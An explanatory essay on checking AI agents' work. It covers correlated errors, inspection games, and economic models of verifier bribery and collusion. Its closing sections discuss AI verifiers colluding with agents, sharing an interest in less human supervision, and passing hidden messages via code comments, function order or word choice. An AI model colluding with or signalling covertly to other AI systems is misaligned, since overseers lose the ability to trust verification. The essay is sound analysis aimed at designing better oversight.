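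The panel's majority answer was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two further datasets the best model beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

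An agent and its verifier are most alike when a model checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, some of them their own and some from other models. Each judgment took place in a fresh session, with the source of the answer hidden. The study found that a model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced the answer itself, even after accounting for how lenient each verifier was and how hard each error was to detect. Because the source was hidden, the models could not have favoured answers labelled as their own, but they might still have favoured their own style.

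A model can also miss errors that it knows how to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) inserted identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own output. Across 14 open models, it measured a blind spot of 64.5%, where models corrected errors in the user's message but missed the same ones in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. A simple prompt can therefore remove some dependence between agent and verifier, but it wouldn't help a model that is sure 03/04 means 4 March.

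### What would make the errors differ

With a good remedy, there is reason to expect its errors to have different causes from the agent's. Suppose a program compares each customer's age in the old and new databases. It may fail because of a lost connection or an incomplete export, but these problems have little to do with why the agent misread the dates. The advantage disappears if the agent, or a similar model, supplies the expected ages. In the coding-agent experiment, tests based on the circle shortcut would have passed programs that used that shortcut.

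Physical measurements also don't depend on a model's predictions, but someone has to interpret them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes A-Lab, an automated laboratory that made dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny showed that its success depended on how well it had identified the compounds.

A formal proof checker provides the strongest separation between the agent's errors and the verifier's. It applies fixed rules to each step, so the agent's misconception can't make it accept an invalid step. As with FormalJudge, though, the statement to be proved can still contain the misconception.

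People learn from different experience than models do, and Kohli's data give some evidence that people's errors vary more. By the same measure, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But the 1986 students made the same mistakes without speaking to one another, and a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation first may adopt its assumptions. The contractor would therefore do better to work out the date format from some old invoices before opening the script.

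Switching to another model family is usually easier, but there is less reason to expect different errors, because developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than the difference between the models.

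A weaker verifier can be the better choice if its errors differ enough from the agent's. In the firm's table, the weaker contractor misses twice as many planted errors as the first but is worth 12 more per script. Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones. The stronger models improved more if the two had made different mistakes before training.

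Other results suggest that a verifier also needs to be reasonably capable. In Song's experiment, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than the model that wrote the work. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports results for several pairs of small models. Mistral-7B's reaction to answers from the much less accurate OLMo-7B was a better guide to which were wrong than OLMo's own uncertainty. But the reaction of Llama-3-8B, which was about as accurate as Mistral, was a worse guide to Mistral's errors than Mistral's own uncertainty.

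Song's result is weaker evidence against light reviewers than it looks. The errors were planted, so the original model's blind spots had little chance to affect the result, and the experiment may understate the value of a different reviewer. The firm can compare the two contractors more fairly by giving both the 20 wrong scripts from its audit, along with some correct ones to measure how often each rejects good work.

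## When the verifier has interests of its own

An audit of 20 wrong scripts shows how many a contractor can catch when he tries, but not whether he will try on the next script. The firm pays him 5 per check. Suppose a real check takes effort that he values at 1, and the firm can't tell whether he made one. He can then accept every script unread and keep the whole 5. If he does, the firm's gain falls from 55 per script to 15, which is less than the 20 it would gain without him.

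The contractor also has something to sell, because the agent would like him to keep quiet about its mistakes.

### When a check is worth the effort

The firm could instead pay the contractor for results, say 20 for each wrong script he catches. He would have to show the fault, such as a customer whose birthday has changed, since otherwise he could reject every script unread and still be paid. With β at 0.2, a check finds the fault in a wrong script four times out of five. If a share x of the scripts are wrong, a check earns him 16x on average and costs him 1, so checking covers its cost only if x is at least 1/16, or 6.25%.

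Suppose the agent decides for each script whether to cheat by submitting careless work. If it cheated less than 6.25% of the time, the contractor would stop checking, and the agent would then do better to cheat every time. If it cheated more often, the contractor would check every script, and with a large enough bonus at stake the agent would do better to take care. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In equilibrium the agent cheats 6.25% of the time, and the contractor checks just often enough to make the agent indifferent between cheating and taking care. With the bonus of 57.1 from the earlier example, the contractor checks a quarter of the scripts. One script in 20 is then wrong but accepted, which costs the firm 15 per script on average.

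The rate of cheating depends only on the contractor's payoffs. If the firm doubled the agent's bonus, the contractor would check only one script in eight, the agent would cheat as often as before, and slightly more bad scripts would get through. Raising the reward for a catch from 20 to 100 would lower the rate of cheating to 1.25%. But no reward can lower it to zero, because a contractor with nothing to catch would stop checking. A reward of 100 would also tempt the agent to submit a bad script on purpose, tell the contractor where the fault is and take a share of the 100, which is more than the bonus it gives up.

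The same problem arises when people outsource computation to strangers. Luu and colleagues named it the "verifier's dilemma" in 2015 in their work on cryptocurrency networks such as Ethereum, where participants are supposed to check one another's computations. Checking earns them nothing and delays their own paid work, so they are tempted to skip it, especially when errors are rare. Shi and Joo's rule that a more reliable agent must post a larger bond addresses the same problem.

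Counting catches is also a poor way to judge a verifier. Suppose 80% of scripts are bad when the verifier checks 20% of them, and 20% are bad when it checks 80%. If checks are perfect, the verifier catches 16 bad scripts in 100 either way. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that sees only the number of offenders caught. When several levels of monitoring produce the same number, the authority can induce only the lowest. Harsher punishment can weaken deterrence because it lowers the maximum monitoring the authority can induce. If the inspector cares strongly about stopping offences, these results reverse and only high levels of monitoring are possible.

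### People who check AI work

Employees who use AI face a similar choice when their mistakes mostly hurt their employer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system unchecked, or delegate it and check the result. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task. The employer cannot dictate which of the three options the worker chooses.

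In their illustrative settings, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI system 65% of the time. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer. The employer's payoff also falls by 30% of the worker's effort. Suppose a worker can't check the AI system's output at all, and doing the task by hand takes effort of 2. Delegating loses her 1.4 on average from the lower success rate but saves her 2 in effort, so she delegates. The employer loses 2.6 and saves 0.6, so it would prefer her to do the work by hand.

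A better AI system can make this worse. If the task takes effort worth only 1, the same worker does it by hand, because she would lose more by delegating than she would save. If the system's success rate rises to 70%, her loss from delegating falls to 0.7, so she switches. The improvement leaves the employer worse off by 1, even though the worker has judged her own interests correctly.

Learning to check can also lower a worker's success rate at first. At the same settings, with the original AI system, a worker whose effort is worth 1 keeps working by hand until she can catch about 35% of the system's errors. She then switches abruptly to delegating everything and checking it, and her success rate falls slightly, to about 74%. Further improvement in her checking would benefit the employer. The switch is abrupt because the model makes the value of delegating proportional to how much she delegates,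 so she gains most by delegating everything or nothing. Huang and colleagues show that adding a cost that rises steeply with delegation makes the switch gradual.

They also fitted the model to one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician got every finding right in 17 cases and the AI system did so in 14. With the system's help, the clinician got every finding right in 15 cases and took about a third less time. They infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the system's errors, though one more correct case would have doubled that estimate. They present the exercise as an illustration of how to use such data, not as a test.

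The choice also depends on who is liable for mistakes. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026), an expert such as a doctor or lawyer decides whether to use an AI system and whether to verify its advice. If the expert is liable for harm to clients, she has the right incentive to verify. If the developer is liable, the expert has less reason to verify, but the developer has more reason to make the system accurate. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should be liable only when it is critical that she verify, and that liability should move to the developer once the technology is accurate enough. Before that point, greater accuracy can lead experts to stop checking while it is still worthwhile.

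Suppose the agent is wrong only 1% of the time and the contractor never rejects a good script. A check takes effort worth 1 and saves the firm 2.4 on average, but the contractor, who is paid 20 for each catch, expects to earn only 0.16 from it.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* extends the problem to groups. Suppose ten colleagues use a chatbot to write a shared handbook. Checking an entry lowers the checker's payoff by 1 but adds 0.3 to the payoff of each of the ten, including the checker. Each person loses 0.7 overall by checking, so nobody does, although everyone would be 2 better off if each person checked an entry. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma. The paper argues that the habit of not checking can become locked in and lower a community's shared standards of evidence, and that communication and institutional norms can prevent this by committing people to check.

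### Bribes and hidden evidence

A verifier who finds a fault can still take a bribe to hide it. Tirole's 1985 working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, describes an engineer who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces and reports to their employer. If the two can't make private deals, a flat wage is enough to keep the engineer honest, because no report pays him more than any other. The model takes his effort as given, so it doesn't matter that a flat wage gives him no reason to inspect the output. If private deals are possible and the employer observes only delivery, the engineer is useless whatever he is paid, because he and the worker will agree on whichever report pays them most.

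The agent can reward the verifier with favours instead of money. A foreman who covers for his workers gets a quiet workshop, and defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with. Such deals are easier to keep up in a long relationship. Tirole saw this as a reason for organisations to rotate their supervisors and hire outside consultants, and for journals to keep referees anonymous.

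In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986), the verifier sometimes finds proof of something that only the agent knew, and otherwise finds nothing. The proof is hard information, which means that the verifier can hide it but can't forge it. For example, a contractor checking a script for a firm can reveal or hide a customer record that the script corrupted, but can't produce such a record if the script works.

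*Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga, 1999) summarises a simpler version from 1992 that shows how much it costs to keep the verifier honest. Suppose a job costs the agent either 10 or 30, and only the agent knows which. The requestor wants the job done in either case. Without a verifier, it pays 30, so a low-cost agent gains 20. A verifier can sometimes prove that the cost is low, and the requestor then pays only 10. The agent would therefore pay the verifier up to 20 to hide that proof.

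Bribes usually lose value on the way, since favours may be worth less to the person who receives them than to the person who does them, and hiding money is a nuisance. If 70% of the value survives, the verifier can get at most 14 for his silence, so the requestor has to pay him at least 14 for the proof. In general, if a share k of a bribe survives and the agent gains G from a hidden report, collusion doesn't pay as long as

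reward for reporting ≥ kG.

Each time the verifier finds proof that an agent has low costs, the requestor still saves 6, because it avoids overpaying by 20 and pays a reward of 14. If half of all agents have low costs and the verifier finds proof in 60% of those cases, he saves the requestor an average of 1.8 per job. If bribes kept their full value, the reward would have to be 20 and he would save the requestor nothing.

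In the 1986 version, bribes keep their full value, so the verifier and the agent must be at least as well off together when they report the proof as when they hide it. The requestor can recover some of the reward for reporting by lowering the verifier's basic wage, but not all of it, because the verifier dislikes risk and wants compensation for an income that depends on what he happens to find.

In the firm's case, G is the agent's bonus. When the contractor checks every script and the bonus is 14.3, paying him 10 per reported fault is enough to keep him honest, and he already earns 20. When he checks only a quarter of the scripts and the bonus is 57.1, the firm needs to pay him 40 per reported fault. If the firm had only one script in a hundred checked and paid a bonus of 1,429 for a pass, the contractor could get 1,000 for overlooking a fault. Large bonuses and rare checks looked cheap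 in the earlier calculation because it assumed an honest verifier.

The agent can also pay the verifier in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

Collusion may cost the requestor nothing if the evidence concerns the agent's effort, as Kessler (2000) proves for hard reports in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*. This could happen if, for example, the firm pays the agent only when the contractor proves that a script is good. The contractor's silence then hurts the agent, so the agent won't pay for it. But the contractor can extort money from the agent by threatening to withhold the proof. This makes honest work less profitable for the agent, whereas bribery reduces the profit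 from cheating because the agent has to share it.

### Reports that nobody can prove

Much of what verifiers report is soft information, which they can invent as well as hide. Baliga quotes a 1959 study of a factory where a chemical solution was about three times its proper strength, although the chemists reported from their daily tests that everything met the standard. The workers called this "graphite analysis", apparently because the chemists needed only a pencil to produce the results.

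Paying 14 for each report of a low cost no longer works, because the verifier can claim that the cost is low whether or not he has learned anything. Tirole concluded in 1986 that a requestor can make no use of such reports. Baliga disagreed, and proposed checking the verifier's report against the agent's. Both know whether the verifier learned anything, and they report at the same time. With the numbers above, the requestor pays them like this when the agent does the job:

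| Reports | Verifier gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both say the cost is low | 14 | 10 |
| Both say the verifier learned nothing | 0 | 30 |
| They disagree | 0 | 0 |

Neither the agent nor the verifier gains by lying alone. If the verifier has learned that the cost is low and they both deny it, the agent gains 20, but it would have to spend all 20 on a bribe to give the verifier the 14 he loses. If he has learned nothing and they both claim the cost is low, the verifier gains 14 and the agent loses 20, so he can't compensate the agent. Soft information therefore costs the requestor no more than hard information.

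However, if the verifier expects the agent always to say that he learned nothing, he gains nothing by contradicting it. Both may then say this every time, which the agent would much prefer because it would always get 30. An unscrupulous verifier could also insist that the cost is low whatever he knows, because the agent also goes unpaid if it contradicts him.

Earlier models assumed the factor k. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) instead derives the friction from the verifier's ignorance. The verifier has imperfect information about the agent's cost, so he doesn't know how large a bribe to ask for. Suppose a false report is worth either 5 or 20 to the agent, with equal probability. If the verifier asks for 5, the agent always agrees. If he asks for 20, the agent agrees half the time, so the expected bribe is 10. He therefore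 asks for 20, and half of the deals fall through, which helps the requestor.

This implies that a corruptible verifier is most useful when he is only partly informed. If he knows the agent's cost exactly, the two can always agree on the lie that benefits them most, and the requestor is in effect dealing with a single party. If his signal carries no information, he can't help the requestor at all. A firm that tries to improve its checks by giving the contractor full access to the agent's records could therefore make him better at spotting faults but also at taking bribes to hide them.

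Those papers concern hidden costs. For hidden effort, Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, find that a verifier with soft reports is useful if and only if the requestor appoints her before the agent acts. If she arrives afterwards, she cannot affect the agent's effort, so she arranges whatever deal pays her best, by bribery or extortion, and her report reveals nothing about what she saw. If she is there from the start, the requestor can pay both her and the agent more when the project succeeds. She then has a reason to promise the agent fair treatment so that it works hard.

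This requires a public measure of success that depends at least partly on effort. The firm might use customer complaints in the month after the move, but the mine owner who couldn't tell pyrite from gold would have no such measure. The verifier must also be able to keep her promise. Tirole had pointed to an opposite danger, that a verifier who was present throughout may cover up a mistake because reporting it would show she supervised badly, as when a colonel protects his regiment.

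The two papers also differ on whether the verifier should control the agent's pay. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues show that the requestor does equally well by contracting only with the verifier and letting the verifier hire the agent. Angelucci and Russo find this worse than paying both directly, because a false report no longer affects the agent's pay, and the verifier makes whichever report pays the most. The firm's problem is mostly hidden effort, so it should probably keep paying the agent itself.

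### Who checks the checker

A second verifier hired to check an unreliable first one also has to put in effort and can also take bribes, so he seems to need a third. As Tirole remarked, setting up a special police corps to check the police doesn't solve everything. Since the 1970s, economists have considered an alternative, giving the monitor whatever profit remains after everyone else has been paid. This works for the owner of a small workshop, but few outside reviewers could take on the risk.

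*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) offers a way to stop the regress. The principal secretly asks the agent to shirk some of the time and rewards the monitor for reporting it. Because the monitor doesn't know when this has happened, he has to look. Airports use the same idea when they insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans. In an earlier version of the paper, Rahman (2009) concluded that "nobody needs to monitor the monitor".

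Suppose the firm secretly orders a bad script 5% of the time, and the agent otherwise works carefully. The contractor gets a basic fee, plus 30 for each ordered fault he reports, minus 2 each time he rejects a script the firm ordered to be good. If he checks every script, he expects to earn 1.2 per script in rewards and lose 0.19 to false alarms, and the remaining 1.01 just covers his effort of 1. If he accepts everything unread, he earns only the fee. If he rejects everything unread, he expects 1.5 per script in rewards but loses 1.9, so he does best to check.

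This removes the difficulty in the inspection game, where the contractor had a reason to look only if the agent really cheated. The firm now orders the faults that keep him looking, so it knows not to run those scripts. If the agent cheats without being told to, the contractor still reports the fault, because he can't tell it from an ordered one. The firm can order faults less often if it raises the reward. A reward of 150 is enough when it orders a fault in one script in a hundred. The firm can bring good behaviour as close to constant as it likes, but never make it fully constant, which economists call virtual enforcement.

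The scheme presupposes a good deal:

- The agent follows the order to do bad work and doesn't tell the contractor. A tip-off would let him collect the reward without checking anything else, and the agent could then cheat the rest of the time.
- Ordered faults look like real ones. If the firm orders deleted tables, the contractor has a reason to look for deleted tables but not for misread dates, which he may not notice in any case.
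- The firm pays when it should. It could save 30 by denying that it ordered a fault, so the contractor needs something like a sealed copy of the order that he can open afterwards.
- The firm can afford rare, large rewards, and the contractor doesn't mind waiting for them.
- Ordered faults do no harm, which is easier to ensure with a script that nobody runs than with surgery.

An AI agent meets some of these conditions more easily than a person would. It can write both a bad script and a good one for the same job with little extra effort. The firm can also keep the order out of everything the verifier reads, provided the agent and the verifier have no other way to communicate.

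### Collusion without payment

In Tirole's model, the agent gives the verifier something in return for silence. An AI verifier may favour the agent without any such exchange. Suppose a developer trains both systems with a reward whenever the firm accepts a script. The verifier will learn to accept bad scripts, even if it has no information that the agent benefits. Economists wouldn't call this collusion, because the two made no deal, but the firm loses just as much. The developer can fix this by rewarding the verifier for accuracy, which requires some cases where the developer knows the right verdict.

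Shared goals are more difficult because the condition kG assumes that the verifier wants the reward and must be bribed to give it up. If both systems want a bad script to run, perhaps because it gives them access to something, the agent doesn't need to offer a bribe, and a reward of 14 may not change the verifier's decision. Systems that take turns as agent and verifier could also exchange favours by accepting each other's work.

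Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and again in a 2022 essay on using advanced AI systems without collusion, that such systems could check one another without all joining forces against their users. He was responding to people who conclude that the risk of collusion makes this kind of checking unsafe. Drexler thinks collusion takes particular conditions, which designers can avoid creating. They can build systems with different training, knowledge and tasks, reward some of them for finding flaws in one another's work, and give them no shared memory in which to build up trust. A system that does one bounded task and then stops has little to gain from a future favour. It also can't be sure that another system will keep its side of a deal, or that the offer isn't a test.

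Using several verifiers also helps. Suppose a bad script gets through only if ten verifiers all keep quiet, and each does so with probability 0.9. If their choices are independent, all ten keep quiet only 35% of the time. One report is enough to stop the script if the verifier can prove what it found. If the information is soft, meaning it can't be proved, the firm has to decide whether to believe one verifier over the other nine.

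Drexler's argument is strongest where designers create these conditions, but critics usually object that designers won't or can't. Running many copies of one model is cheaper than building ten different ones. If the ten verifiers are copies and make the same choice, the probability that all keep quiet is 0.9 again. Copies may not need to communicate to coordinate, since each can predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. Even systems from different developers may have learned similar goals from similar training. Shared traits can cause honest verifiers to miss the same errors, and might also help dishonest ones coordinate.

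Giving the systems different tasks solves only part of this problem. A system trained to find flaws and one trained to write scripts may have different goals for a given script, but both may benefit from less human supervision. Whether this shared interest would lead them to cooperate depends on whether they have lasting goals. Drexler expects that systems built for bounded tasks need not have any. His critics doubt that developers will build only such systems when systems that pursue long-term goals are more useful.

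The most practical objection is that agents can communicate through hidden channels. An agent can put a message to the verifier in a script's comments, in the order of the script's functions or in a choice between two equally good words. A shared file can serve as an unintended memory, which also makes rewinding fail. In August 2026 METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another on a large scale in July. Designers therefore have to test for the isolation that Drexler's argument relies on.

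Rahman's idea suggests one such test, in which the firm secretly orders the agent to propose a deal to the verifier and rewards the verifier for reporting the offer. A verifier that can't tell an ordered offer from a real one then has a reason to report both. The test wouldn't detect copies that cooperate without communicating, and it works only if the verifier values the reward more than what the agent offers.
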